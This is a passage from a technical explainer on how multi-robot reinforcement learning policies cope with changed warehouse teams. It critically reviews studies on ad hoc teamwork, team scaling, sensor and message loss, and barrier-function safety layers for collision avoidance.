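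Many teams share one set of weights, so robots usually train with copies of themselves. Here each drone had trained with three different policies and never with a copy of its own. A warehouse could create the same problem by replacing a broken robot with a copy of its neighbour. Copying does not always do so much harm. *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026) found only a small loss when one trained policy ran on every agent in teams of three to five.

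Both the league-trained drones and those trained against past versions completed about 90% of the race in groups of four, the number they had trained with. In groups of eight, the league-trained drones completed only 56%, but this was still more than drones trained with the other methods. Averaged over all group sizes, the league-trained drones crashed in 23% of cases, compared with 78% for drones trained alone.

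These completion figures give the average share of the race that a drone flew before it crashed or finished. A drone that crashes at the last of the 21 gates still scores 95%, so a completion of 90% does not mean that nine drones in ten finished.

The group also flew the league-trained policy on real 220-gram drones at up to 22 metres per second. The drones completed every race when they flew alone, in pairs and in threes. In groups of four, their average completion rate was 90.87% over twelve flights, which came from only three races because each drone's flight is counted separately. They missed 23 of 252 gates, more than one drone could miss in one flight, so at least two of the twelve flights ended in a crash. In races against a Swiss champion pilot, the drones' completion rate was 100% one against one and 92% when three of them flew with him. His own rates were 53% and 58%.

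The flight arena was an easier setting than a warehouse floor. Forty-two cameras supplied the positions of all the drones, and a single desktop computer ran all the policies, although each policy used only its own drone's observations.

Racing is also competitive. Each drone earned rewards for its own progress and rank, and penalties for flying too close to others or hitting them. Warehouse robots also need to avoid collisions, but they share a task. A race doesn't test whether two robots can carry a beam together or resolve a deadlock, because no drone needs another's help.

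Geles and colleagues suggest that training of this kind can lead to systems that are "safe by design rather than by restriction". It greatly reduced crashes and barely slowed the drones. But it is hard to call 56% completion safe, or even 90%, since a warehouse could not operate for long if a tenth of its journeys ended in collisions. A heavier penalty for flying close to others improved completion but slowed the drones down, so the group could have chosen a safer setting.

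### Robots that are meant to adapt while they work

The league teaches a drone to cope with many kinds of other drones, but its training ends before the race. A robot that could learn a new teammate's habits while working with it would depend less on knowing the right convention beforehand. *In-context reinforcement learning* is an attempt to train such robots. The network receives a long record of recent actions and results as part of its input, and training rewards outputs that use this record well. The network's weights don't change after deployment, so it can adapt only by using the record.

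*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ICRL4AHT, a test for such networks. It uses OvercookedV2, a game in which two players cook and deliver dishes in a small kitchen. Each player receives information about only a five-by-five patch of squares. Players earn points for correct deliveries and lose points for wrong ones, and the recipe changes after each correct delivery.

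The benchmark separates training teammates from test teammates unusually strictly. All 80 training teammates were produced by reinforcement learning, using four algorithms meant to create variety. The test teammates were all hand-written programs, five in each of four families. These families ranged from one that contributed very little on its own to one that could do nearly the whole job. To check that the two groups differed, the researchers gave them the same situations. A learned teammate and a hand-written one typically chose different actions in more than half of them.

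The study concentrated on two adaptive methods. Algorithm Distillation trains a network on records of another agent improving from random to skilled play. The hope is that the network will then keep improving by using the record of its own play. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer is given a record of play with a teammate and learns to output a skilled player's action. The researchers later added AMAGO-Offline, which trains directly for reward. The table shows average scores with the hand-written teammates.

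| Player | Familiar kitchens | New kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| AMAGO-Offline | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random baseline | 7.4 | 8.0 |

Jing and colleagues' detailed results are more mixed than their statement that adaptive methods frequently did worse than the random baseline. Across the two main methods, six familiar kitchens and four families of teammates, the adaptive player scored lower than the random one in 9 of 48 comparisons, the same in 10 and higher in 29. Eight of those nine lower scores were in a single kitchen, where the adaptive players scored as low as −23.4 while the random player scored 0. In the two new kitchens, the adaptive player scored lower in 10 of 16 comparisons, although four of those differences were 0.2 points or less.

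Each test ran for 100 episodes with the same teammate, and on average the players scored hardly better at the end than at the beginning. Larger networks, longer records and direct information about the teammate's actions made little difference. With unfamiliar teammates trained by reinforcement learning, the players scored somewhat better but still showed little sign of adapting.

With the most helpful teammates, a random player scored close to 40 in most of the familiar kitchens, because its partner did the work. A good team score can therefore be almost no evidence of the newcomer's ability. Engineers can check this by running the team again with the newcomer parked out of the way. If the team does no worse, the newcomer was contributing nothing when active, and in the kitchen with the negative scores it was making the team do worse.

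The benchmark covers one two-player game, with teammates that never change their behaviour. Its main comparison also lacks a player trained specifically for each hand-written teammate, so it's unclear how high a score is possible with the least helpful ones. The benchmark still gives reason to distrust a supplier who says that a robot will adapt to new teammates but offers only results from familiar ones.

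### Recombining learned policies

A robot could also carry a library of policies and pick from it as conditions change. For a single robot, *generalised policy improvement* makes this safe in the limited sense that the robot provably does no worse than the best policy in the library. The robot stores the value it expects from each action under each policy, and always takes the action with the highest stored value. To handle new goals, it can store *successor features*, which are expected quantities such as deliveries made or metres driven, and multiply them by the weights of the current goal to get a value.

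The proof assumes that the robot's world behaves as it did when the values were measured. That world includes the robot's teammates, so if they start recombining their policies too, the stored values go out of date. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (Zhao and Li, 2026) proves that the guarantee then fails, even if each robot's reward depends only on its own actions.

Their example has two robots and two steps. At each step, each robot chooses action A or B and earns the points below. The points available at the second step depend on whether the robots' first choices matched.

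| Points for each action | Robot 1: A | Robot 1: B | Robot 2: A | Robot 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 33 | 48 | 56 | 94 |
| Second step, if the first choices matched | 36 | 60 | 119 | 84 |
| Second step, if they differed | 101 | 27 | 59 | 34 |

In the best library policy, robot 1 starts with A and robot 2 with B. Both then choose A, and the team earns 33 + 94 + 101 + 59 = 287.

Now each robot picks its own first action from its stored values. Robot 1's values were measured while robot 2 chose B. They are 33 + 101 = 134 for A and 48 + 36 = 84 for B, so robot 1 chooses A. Robot 2's values were measured while robot 1 chose A. They are 56 + 119 = 175 for A and 94 + 59 = 153 for B, so robot 2 also chooses A. The first choices now match, and the 101 points included in robot 1's value for A are no longer available. Even with the best second step from there, the team earns 33 + 56 +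 60 + 119 = 268. A planner that chose for both robots could have earned 321.

Zhao and Li describe such a result as worse than every policy in the library. In this example, it is worse than the best policy but better than the other, which earns 213. Their description would be true if the weaker policy were deleted, because that policy does not affect either robot's choices.

In their paper, "safe" means that the team's score does not fall below the library's best. It does not mean that nobody gets hurt, though their simulation does include collisions. Two agents collected resources on a five-by-five grid, and the researchers varied the chance that they would collide when both headed for the same cell. Independent recombination scored 39 when these conflicts never caused a collision and 7 when they always did. In a version where the agents wanted different cells, the collision setting made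 no difference. Recombining policies therefore carries little risk for robots that rarely meet, but is riskier for robots in a crowded aisle.

Zhao and Li also prove that the guarantee always holds if the whole team switches together to a policy that was trained as a whole. In the grid, this rule scored about 31 at every collision setting. The proof assumes that every agent knows the full state, so robots with only local observations would need a shared signal to tell them when to switch. The rule also cannot help when the library has no policy for the new combination, for example if nobody has trained the twenty originals with the ten newcomers.

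The researchers' own solution adds a trained selector that chooses a library policy for each agent. It did much better than the whole-team rule when the agents wanted different cells, and about as well when they competed for the same ones. The basic selector takes the state of the whole team as input, which a robot in a decentralised fleet does not have.

### What training can do about it

The easiest remedy for the mixed fleet is to load the original twenty robots' policy onto the ten newcomers, which are the same model. This needs no new training. If the original robots all share one set of weights, it removes every mismatched pair. The team is still larger than any in training, so its size needs a separate test. If each original robot has its own policy, the copies may get in each other's way, as the drones did.

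If the robots come from different makers, the makers can agree on a convention in advance, as in road traffic, for example by penalising robots in training for keeping left. This works for any convention that somebody has thought of, but the robots may still depend on habits that nobody noticed.

Other-Play, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, tries to stop arbitrary conventions from forming at all. Engineers list the symmetries of the task, meaning the changes that leave it essentially the same, such as swapping left and right in an aisle. During training, the method applies a randomly chosen symmetry φ to the partner's policy and maximises the average result:

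maximise the average over φ of J( π₁, φ(π₂) )

In the aisle, half the partner's moves to the left become moves to the right, and vice versa. A robot that always picks the same side then passes half the time, whichever side it picks, so training favours neither side. The robot can improve only by learning behaviour that works in both cases, such as a rule that a robot without a load backs out of the aisle for a robot with one.

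The original tests were weak because the same researchers trained all the partners with the same code. Wolski and colleagues therefore wrote 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in details such as the type of network and the learning rate schedule. They trained each version eight times for a cooperative game called Yokai and dropped the 11 versions that played badly even with their own partners. Among the rest, policies from the same version scored 4.89 together on average and policies from different versions scored 4.85, which is well within the margin of error. For this method, separate runs of one program seem to be a fair substitute for separate programmers, though the evidence comes from a single game. Other-Play still works only if every maker uses it, and it only removes conventions that correspond to a symmetry on the list.

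Other methods, including the drone league, allow for differing conventions by exposing the robot to many of them. It is hard to generate partners that differ in ways that matter, and training with a hundred robots that all keep right is no better than training with one. L-BRDiv, one of the algorithms behind the ICRL4AHT training teammates, looks for a small set of partners that together require every kind of response a robot might need. *ROTATE* (2025) keeps generating new partners as the robot learns. It looks for partners with which the robot does much worse than a robot trained specifically to work with them. This comparison helps it avoid teammates that nobody could work with, which would teach the robot nothing. *PopGen* (2026) uses written prompts to generate partners whose behaviour differs in meaning, not just in small details of movement.

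Training with varied teammates helps, but it is hard to know when they are varied enough. Jing and colleagues generated 80 teammates with four diversity-seeking algorithms, and these still behaved very differently from simple hand-written ones. An operator who relies on varied training should find out which teammates the manufacturer generated and whether any resembled the actual newcomers.

A robot can also learn to model its teammates. Wang and colleagues developed a method called POAM for teams in which the designer controls only some of the robots. One network compresses a robot's own observations and actions so far into a short list of numbers. During training, two other networks are trained to reconstruct the teammates' observations and actions from that list, so the list has to contain useful information about them. The policy receives the list along with its usual inputs. Once deployed,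 the robot needs only its own history.

Wang and colleagues tested POAM on a simulated pursuit task and four battles from the video game StarCraft II. It reached higher final scores than the alternatives on three of the five tasks. Its predictions improved within an episode as the robot gathered more evidence about the team. One alternative was a policy that had trained as the only controlled agent and then ran on several agents at once. It did well on some tasks but not consistently, which supports the doorway example, where two copies of a good single newcomer did worse than two robots with different roles.

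POAM performed worse on every task when its teammates came from training runs it had not encountered. It still scored higher than the same method without the teammate model, clearly on three tasks and slightly on the other two. The tests did not cover communication or differences in equipment, two of the things most likely to change in a warehouse.

Timing is also a problem for any method that learns about a teammate by watching it. If two robots approach head-on at 2 metres per second each and detect each other at 4 metres, they have one second before they touch. A model that needs several encounters to recognise that a robot keeps left will not have recognised this in time for the first encounter.

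GPAT, from Nigam, Parikh and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement*, applies the library idea to new teammates. The newcomer draws on all the policies it has learned with earlier teams. To make their stored values less dependent on those teams, GPAT measures each robot's own contribution, called a difference reward:

Dᵢ = r(what the team did) − r(the same, but with robot i's action replaced by a default)

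Robot i gets no credit for a delivery that would have happened anyway. LIRA, the group's laboratory at the University of Illinois, reports in its announcement *Our paper on ad hoc teaming was accepted to AAMAS 2026!* (2025) that the combination improved coordination with new teammates in several environments, including Overcooked.

Nigam and colleagues also demonstrated GPAT on physical robots, which few studies of ad hoc teamwork have done. The demonstration shows that the method can run on real hardware, but it is too small to give a failure rate. They acknowledge that the single-robot guarantee does not carry over to a new team, because new teammates change how the world responds. To restore it, the robots would have to re-measure the value of every stored policy with the new team, which takes a great deal of practice together. On a working floor, that practice would involve the collisions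 and blockages that the operator wants to avoid, so it has to happen in a simulator that runs the newcomers' actual policies.

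## Checking the effect of more robots, different robots and lost messages

If all thirty robots run the original policy, they follow the same conventions, but the policy was trained in a team of twenty. Changes in team size, or in the robots' bodies, sensors, radio links or working order, can cause failures even when every robot follows the same conventions.

### Why thirty robots differ from twenty

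A team of n robots contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so increasing the team by half, from 20 robots to 30, multiplies the number of pairs by 2.3, from 190 to 435. The number of groups of three grows faster, from 1,140 to 4,060. Three robots arriving at a crossing together may have been rare in training but become common in December.

Crowding also changes what each robot observes. If the robots are spread evenly over the same floor, the distance to the sixth-nearest neighbour shrinks by about 18%. It shrinks more near the packing stations, where robots bunch up. Each distance in the input may have occurred in training, but the combination may be new, for example six neighbours all within two metres. The network will still output an action for a new combination, but no reward in training will have corrected that action.

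Adding robots can also cause problems abruptly. Suppose a crossing can pass ten robots a minute, and a fleet of 20 sends eight a minute through it. With 25 robots, the crossing is full. With 30, twelve arrive every minute, and the queue grows by two a minute until it blocks something else. Tests with 22 or 24 robots would give little warning of this queue.

### Networks that accept any number of teammates

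An ordinary neural network needs an input of fixed length, which is why the warehouse policy takes in exactly six neighbours. A *graph network* avoids this limit. It treats the robots as points, links those within range of each other, computes a short list of numbers for each link, and combines the lists into one. Many designs combine them by *attention*, a weighted average in which the network itself sets the weights:

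wⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

output = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ

Here vⱼ is the list describing teammate j, and eⱼ is a score for how much that teammate currently matters. The output has the same length however many teammates there are, so an engineer can add robots without changing or retraining the network.

Software that runs with more robots may still control them badly. Suppose the network gives a robot on a collision course a score of 3 and every harmless robot a score of 0. With two harmless robots nearby, the dangerous one gets 91% of the weight. With twenty, it gets 50%, and the other half of the output describes harmless robots. If the policy learned to brake when an oncoming robot dominates the output, it may now brake late. Adding up the lists without weights prevents this dilution, but the sum can then grow larger than any that occurred in training. The racing drones had an attention encoder and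 coped much worse in groups of eight than in the groups of four they had trained in.

### From three robots to twenty-one

Some methods carry over to much larger teams, at least in simulation. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, trained policies with three robots and ran them with up to 21 on a map of the same size. With 21 robots, the density is seven times as high and there are 210 pairs of robots instead of 3.

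Their design splits the work in two. Every eight steps, a learned policy with an attention network picks a nearby waypoint for the robot. A fixed controller, which contains nothing learned, then drives towards the waypoint while keeping clear of the nearest robots and obstacles. For each neighbour it enforces

(R + d₀ + v²/2a)² − D² ≤ 0

where D is the distance between the two, R the distance at which they would touch, d₀ a fixed margin, v the closing speed and a the braking power. The required gap thus grows with the braking distance, much like the braking strips in the spacing requirement. To enforce the limit, the controller adds a non-negative quantity, the slack, that brings the left side up to exactly zero. It then allows only movements that keep the total at zero. The permitted combinations of position and slack form a surface, the *constraint manifold*, and a robot that stays on it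 cannot break the limit.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on four tasks on flat ground and two with drones. In teams of three, 98.6% to 99.9% of robots stayed safe for a whole run. In larger teams, the share stayed close to 100%, while it fell sharply for the purely learned alternatives. On most tasks, the method also got a larger share of robots to their goals than any alternative did.

These percentages are per robot, but an assessor cares about the whole floor. If 99% of robots stay safe in a team of 21, an average run has 0.21 unsafe robots. Even if unsafe robots always collide in pairs, roughly one run in ten would have a collision. A run on flat ground lasted only 128 steps.

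The group also proved that the controller prevents collisions in a team of any size, under certain assumptions, some of which can fail when robots are crowded. Each robot applies the limit only to a fixed number of nearest neighbours. A robot on a flat floor can also accelerate in only two independent directions, so the controller can exactly satisfy at most two binding limits at once, but a robot hemmed in on three sides has three. Guo and colleagues say the causes of the remaining violations, which affected fewer than 2% of robots, include both of these restrictions, the gaps between time steps and errors in estimating neighbours' positions.

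The proof also requires every robot to run the controller. The gap between two robots allows for the braking power of both, so it is too small if one of them is a newcomer that doesn't brake.

### Which collision rate to measure

In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) measured collisions in simulated teams of three to ten agents. Each team had to cover as many landmarks as it had members without overlapping. Their method, CG-CMARL, uses a network to estimate, for every pair of agents, how much each combination of actions would help the task and how much it would risk a collision. The agents then exchange messages to find the joint action with the best total over all pairs. The results below are for one setting of the balance between task and safety.

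| Agents | Pairs | Colliding pairs at an average step | Rate per pair | Landmarks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.0034 | 0.00113 | 17.5% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0103 | 0.00172 | 26.8% |
| 6 | 15 | 0.0289 | 0.00193 | 28.7% |
| 10 | 45 | 0.0534 | 0.00119 | 21.8% |

Total collisions rose more than fifteenfold from three agents to ten, but the rate per pair was almost the same with ten as with three. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues conclude that the apparent decline in safety comes almost entirely from the larger number of pairs. This is a reasonable diagnosis of the method, but a person standing among ten robots is exposed to all 45 pairs. A collision was in progress at about one step in 300 with three agents and about one in 19 with ten.

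A decision about putting a team into service should therefore rest on the total number of breaches per hour or per shift, since the spacing requirement limits that total. The rate per pair helps to explain why the total changes. Suppose the twenty warehouse robots breach the spacing limit ten times a day. If each pair behaves as before, thirty robots on the same floor will breach it about 23 times a day. A count of 23 would therefore mean that the policy handles each encounter as well as before, although the site is more dangerous, while a count of 60 would mean that encounters are more likely to end in a breach when the floor is crowded.

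If the operator extends both the fleet and the building by half, each robot has as many neighbours as before, so breaches should rise only to about 15 and the rate per pair should fall by a third. A constant rate per pair would then be a bad result.

The collision rate in the table also stays flat partly because of how the test was set up. To prevent overcrowding, the researchers made the agents smaller in teams of more than four, and at ten agents each had 63% of its original radius. By a rough calculation, if the agents were scattered at random over the square, a given pair would overlap about 2% of the time at the original size and 0.8% at the reduced size. The measured rate was about 6% of the random rate with three agents and 15% with ten, so relative to random placement, the larger team was worse at avoiding collisions.

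The table also doesn't show that a network trained for one team size works for another. The network's input grows from 16 numbers with three agents to 30 with ten, so each team size needed its own network. The results are averages of only two training runs per size.

The last column matters because robots can avoid collisions by not doing their task. With ten agents, one version of QMIX, a widely used training method, had 0.0193 colliding pairs per step, about a third of CG-CMARL's figure in the table, but it covered none of the landmarks. A report of a warehouse's collision rate should therefore also give the number of deliveries.

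Even the total doesn't measure how severe the collisions are. It adds one for every step in which two agents overlap, so a fifty-step overlap counts fifty times and a brief hit at full speed counts once. Colliding agents pass through each other in the simulation, but on a real floor the assessor needs the number of separate collisions and the speed of each.

### Robots with different bodies

An omnidirectional robot can move sideways out of another robot's path, but a car-like robot can turn only while it is moving. A robot whose controller treats both types as equally able to dodge will sometimes leave too little room. Designers can give the network a label for each type of robot, but the network will not have learned what a label means if that type was absent from training.

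*Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces the label with a description of what the robot can do at that moment. The software calculates how much the robot could change its velocity in each direction within a short time, then compresses the result into 18 numbers, which neighbouring robots receive as part of their input. A car-like robot's description therefore changes with its speed.

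The group trained two networks together. One learns a *barrier function*, a score meant to be positive in safe situations and negative in dangerous ones. The other is the policy, which learns to act so that the score doesn't fall below zero. Kim and colleagues proved that robots which always meet this condition never collide, provided the learned score correctly identifies which situations are safe. But nothing enforces the condition when the policy is deployed.

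Training used eight simulated robots, two each of four types, on a floor 10 metres square. The tests used 16 to 128 robots on a floor 22 metres square. With 128 robots of the types used in training, 98.9% kept their distance throughout and 95.2% also reached their goals.

This transfer is impressive because the floor with 128 robots was 3.3 times as crowded as in training. The tests with 16 and 32 robots were less crowded than training, even though the teams were larger, so the number of robots alone is a poor measure of how hard a test is. At a safety rate of 98.9%, an average of 1.4 robots came too close to something in each run with 128 robots, and runs lasted at most 90 simulated seconds. Some of these were near misses, because the required distance can include a margin around the robot's body.

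Robots with unfamiliar bodies were safer when they more closely resembled the robots used in training. After training with all four types, the group introduced robots that steered like the car-like ones but could not reverse, and safety averaged 98%. It averaged 86% when the group left car-like robots out of training and then introduced them. No robot in that training had a turning ability that depended so strongly on its speed. In the test with 128 robots, using descriptions still kept the car-like newcomers safe about 42 percentage points more often than using either method based on type labels. Small changes to a familiar body had little effect. Moving the steering limit from 40 degrees to 30 or 50 changed the safety rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

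Kim and colleagues also ran the policy on five small wheeled robots in an area 3.8 metres square. The robots were all the same model, so software restricted their movements to imitate the unfamiliar types. In the run they illustrate, robots using their policy avoided collisions, while robots using the label-based methods collided. This is encouraging but does not give a failure rate.

TeamHOI, MorphHOI and Heave-Ho also report transfer to larger or mixed teams, so a learned policy does not necessarily fail when the team grows or a new robot model joins. An operator can reasonably expect transfer when the new robot resembles one from training and the floor is not much more crowded, but still has to check that it happened.

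### Missing and degraded sensors

The newer warehouse robot with only a forward-facing camera has no range readings from behind, but the old policy's input includes them, so the software has to fill in values. The simulator in *DC-Ada* (Alqithami, 2026) fills missing range readings with the maximum value, which is also the reading for a clear path. Alqithami points out that a policy may therefore treat a missing sensor as free space. The warehouse robot could then reverse into another robot it cannot detect.

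Alqithami trained policies for teams of four simulated robots with full sensors, then froze the policies and removed some of the robots' sensors. In the worst case, one robot had only a laser scanner, one only a colour camera and one only a depth camera. The fourth had both cameras and a laser scanner with reduced range and resolution.

In the warehouse task, the average reward barely changed, from 254.7 with full sensors to 251.6 in the worst case. But in the worst case the robots delivered only 0.14 packages per run on average. At 100 points per delivery, that accounts for only about 14 of the 252 points. Most of the rest came from a small bonus at every step for being near a package or a drop-off point. The robots reached the target of two deliveries in 1.2% of runs in the worst case, and even with full sensors no method reached it in more than about 2%. Because performance was already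 so poor with full sensors, this test can't show whether a competent team would withstand the same loss.

DC-Ada is a way to repair the mismatch without retraining the policy. Each robot gets a small extra network that adjusts its sensor data before the policy receives them. The method tests random changes to this network in short runs and keeps those that raise the team's reward. With the worst sensor set, it raised the completion rate from 4.0% to 12.4% in a mapping task and from 12.5% to 14.7% in search and rescue. In the warehouse, the rise from 1.2% to 1.4% was within the variation between runs.

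A simpler repair, rescaling the inputs to a standard range, gave the best warehouse reward but reduced mapping completions to zero, so a repair that helps in one task can harm another. The random trials would also have to run in a simulator, and the adjusted robots would then need their own tests. The main results are rewards and completed tasks, which give little evidence of how many collisions a missing sensor causes.

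### Lost messages

Radio traffic also grows with the number of pairs of robots. If every robot reports to every other, twenty robots send 380 reports at each step and thirty send 870. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos, 2026) reduces this traffic by dividing the fleet into four groups, each with its own coordinator. For 100 robots, at most 300 reports pass between groups, compared with 9,900 if all robots report to each other.

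When a message from another group fails to arrive, a network with a memory of earlier messages estimates its contents. The coordinator's policy then proposes an action for each robot in its group. Before the robots move, a filter works out every square that robots in other groups could reach in the next step and looks for a set of actions that avoids all those squares. It checks up to 500 alternatives, each changing the actions of at most two robots. If none is safe, the whole group waits.

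Sun and colleagues simulated fleets of 20 to 100 robots. With 20% of messages lost, they recorded no collisions in 100 runs at each of five fleet sizes from 40 to 100, and the filter changed fewer than 8% of the proposed actions. The collision results cover only this loss rate. They also tested losses of up to 60% with 40 and 60 robots. More robots reached their goals than with IC3Net, an earlier method for learned communication.

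The study shows that engineers can design for lost messages, but it doesn't test whether policies trained for one configuration work in another. The researchers trained a separate set of policies for each configuration, with the same rate of message loss in training as in the test. An operator who adds ten robots or puts up steel racking creates a configuration that none of these tests covers. The groups also have central coordinators whose contact with their own robots never fails, so the team is only partly decentralised.

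The pattern of losses matters as much as the rate. If each message has an independent 20% chance of being lost, the chance of losing five in a row is about 1 in 3,000, so the estimates rarely have to cover a long gap. But steel racking can block every message between two robots for as long as it stands between them, and the estimate then gets older and less accurate at each step. Sun and colleagues note that the filter's protection depends on an accurate estimate, because if the estimated position is wrong, the filter keeps the robots away from the wrong squares.

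### A teammate that breaks down

A policy may never encounter a broken robot in training, because simulated robots carry out the actions their policies choose. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents MARTA, which adds faults to training. One extra learner, the Switcher, decides at each step whether a robot should malfunction, and which one. Another, the Adversary, chooses the faulty robot's actions, either at random or to do the most harm. The other robots learn to cope with these faults.

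Each fault reduces the Switcher's reward, so it learns to cause faults only where they do serious damage. In a simulated road junction, it concentrated them at the crossings and at the entry and exit points. Constant faults would tend to make the team too cautious to get much done.

Mguni and colleagues report that final performance improved by up to 116.7% in StarCraft battles, 44.6% in a foraging game and 21.4% in a pursuit game. These are the largest gains, all from simulated games, and a higher game score does not measure how often a warehouse robot would hit a stationary one. At most one agent malfunctions at a time. The group's proofs that training converges apply to simpler ways of storing the learned values than the deep networks used in the experiments.

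A flat battery stops a robot's radio as well as its motors. If neighbouring robots know its position only from its messages, they can mistake the aisle where it has stopped for an empty one, just as a robot can mistake a missing range reading for a clear path. Testers should therefore switch off a robot's motors and radio together at crossings and exits, where the damage is likely to be greatest.

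### What theory says about a changed team

Mathematics can limit how much a change of team matters, but the limits are loose. Suppose that replacing some teammates changes the probability of any next event by at most ε, whatever the current situation. Imagine the old team and the new one running side by side from the same start, matched so that they do the same thing as often as possible. At each step they part ways with probability at most ε. After H steps, they have parted with probability at most Hε, and until then either both have had a collision or neither has. Hence

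| P(collision with new team) − P(collision with old team) | ≤ Hε

A robot that decides five times a second takes 18,000 steps in an hour. To guarantee that the chance of a collision in that hour rises by no more than one percentage point, ε must be below about one in 1.8 million. A slight recalibration of a sensor might conceivably meet this condition. Replacing a robot that keeps right with one that keeps left does not meet it, because ε is close to 1 when two robots meet head-on, and the formula then gives no guarantee. The formula also applies only to teams of equal size, because adding a robot changes what counts as a situation.

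In 2022, Anuj Mahajan and colleagues derived more specific bounds for cooperative teams whose members' capabilities change, starting with the case where the team's dynamics depend linearly on those capabilities. Such results support the common-sense expectation that a slightly faster robot will change the outcome only slightly. They are less useful for conventions, such as which side to keep to, because two robots with identical motors and sensors can follow different ones.

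Amaya-Corredor and colleagues put an upper bound on a different error, the gap between the values their pairwise method learns and the true values for the whole team. One part of the gap comes from considering the agents two at a time, and another from message passing that fails to find the best joint action. Both parts are multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if the discount factor γ is 0.99. The second part can grow with the team, because the pairs form more loops for messages to circulate in. The analysis also assumes that each robot's movement depends only on its own action, which is true of simulated agents that pass through each other but not of robots in an aisle, where a stopped robot can block the others.

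A guarantee can avoid these difficulties if it assumes nothing about what the teammates will choose to do. The filter of Sun and colleagues makes no such assumption about robots in other groups. If it has their true positions and finds a safe set of actions, no robot in its own group will collide with them in the next step, whatever policies they run. The filter needs the other robots' positions and how far they can move in one step, which are much easier to establish for a new robot than its conventions.

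## Adding a safety layer that overrides dangerous actions

A *safety layer* checks each action that a robot's policy proposes and replaces any it classifies as dangerous. Sun and colleagues, for example, put such a filter on their simulated warehouse fleets. A good layer blocks actions that would lead to a collision, so engineers don't have to predict what a neural network will do in an unfamiliar team. They still have to justify the layer itself, which is usually simpler than the policy and easier to analyse. But most layers rely on assumptions about the other robots, and these may not hold after the team changes.

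### Stop zones

The simplest layer is a laser scanner that cuts the drive power when anything enters a zone in front of the robot. Factories have used such scanners on driverless vehicles for decades. The scanner and brakes contain no learned parts, so an independent body can test and certify them together. They work without exchanging messages, and they stop the robot for people and boxes as well as for other robots of any make.

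The zone has to be long enough for two moving robots, though. A zone of 2.6 metres, the warehouse robot's stopping distance at full speed, protects a person standing still. But two robots driving at each other would both react at 2.6 metres and collide while each was still moving at about 1.6 metres per second. Even a zone of 4 metres, the longest their sensors allow, prevents the collision only at the lower speed limit of 1.7 metres per second.

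A stop zone also has only one response, so two robots that stop facing each other stay there until something else intervenes. Shields and barrier functions let robots do more than stop. For a *shield*, engineers use a model to compute in advance a list of the safe actions in every situation. A shield can enforce complicated rules, such as which robot goes first at a doorway, but the list gets very long as the team grows. A *control barrier function* is a formula that limits how fast a robot may approach a danger. It is quick to calculate and suits smooth movement, but engineers have to express each danger as a number, such as a distance.

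### The barrier condition

For two robots, let

h = distance between them − safe margin

The robots keep their margin as long as h is not negative. The barrier condition limits how fast h may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The closer the robots are, the more slowly they may approach each other. With α = 1 per second, they may approach at up to 2 metres per second when h is 2 metres, but only 0.1 metres per second when h is 0.1 metres.

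To see why this keeps them apart, multiply h by e^(αt) and take the rate of change:

d/dt ( h·e^(αt) ) = ( dh/dt + αh )·e^(αt) ≥ 0

The product never falls, so it always stays at or above its starting value h(0), and therefore

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt)

The right-hand side keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Robots that start more than the safe margin apart always stay more than the safe margin apart.

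The layer uses this condition to correct the policies' proposals as little as possible. Let p₁ and p₂ be the velocities that the two policies propose, u₁ and u₂ the velocities that the robots will carry out, and n the direction from robot 2 to robot 1. The layer solves

minimise |u₁ − p₁|² + |u₂ − p₂|², subject to n·(u₁ − u₂) ≥ −αh

The left side of the constraint is dh/dt. If the proposed actions already satisfy the constraint, the layer changes nothing. It also doesn't restrict sideways movement, so the robots can still slide past each other.

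Real robots can't change velocity instantly, so engineers usually apply the condition a second time. They define ψ = dh/dt + α₁h and require dψ/dt ≥ −α₂ψ, which limits acceleration instead of velocity and makes the robot brake earlier. The constants have to suit the robot's brakes. A robot that approaches a shelf at exactly the permitted speed v = α₁h has to decelerate at α₁v. If it is moving at 2 m/s and can brake at no more than 1 m/s², α₁ can be at most 0.5, and the robot has to start slowing when h is 4 metres. With a larger α₁, the layer would eventually require harder braking than the robot is capable of.

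### The hidden assumption about teammates

In a decentralised team, no computer chooses both velocities. Each robot usually takes half the duty:

n·u₁ ≥ −αh/2 and −n·u₂ ≥ −αh/2

The two halves add up to the full condition. With α = 1 per second and h = 0.5 metres, the two robots may approach each other at up to 0.5 metres per second, so each may advance at up to 0.25 metres per second.

Suppose the other robot is a newcomer without the layer and approaches at 1 metre per second. To satisfy the full condition, the robot with the layer must back away at 0.5 metres per second. But a layer that enforces only its own half of the condition still lets its robot advance at 0.25 metres per second. If it does, the safe margin begins to shrink after about 0.45 seconds, even though the layer is working as designed.

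A layer that measures the newcomer's speed can respond correctly, but the robot needs room to reverse. As h shrinks, the robot has to back away faster, eventually at almost 1 metre per second. After five seconds it has reversed about 4.5 metres. If a shelf or another robot is behind it, no permitted action is left. The newer model has only a forward-facing camera, so it reverses without sensing what is behind it.

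The formal guarantees depend on the same assumption. In *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that robots with different kinds of drive stay a safe distance apart under three conditions. All robots must enforce their share of the distance requirement at the same time, each robot must always have a permitted action, and the team must start in a safe state. An operator who adds ten robots without the layer breaks the first condition.

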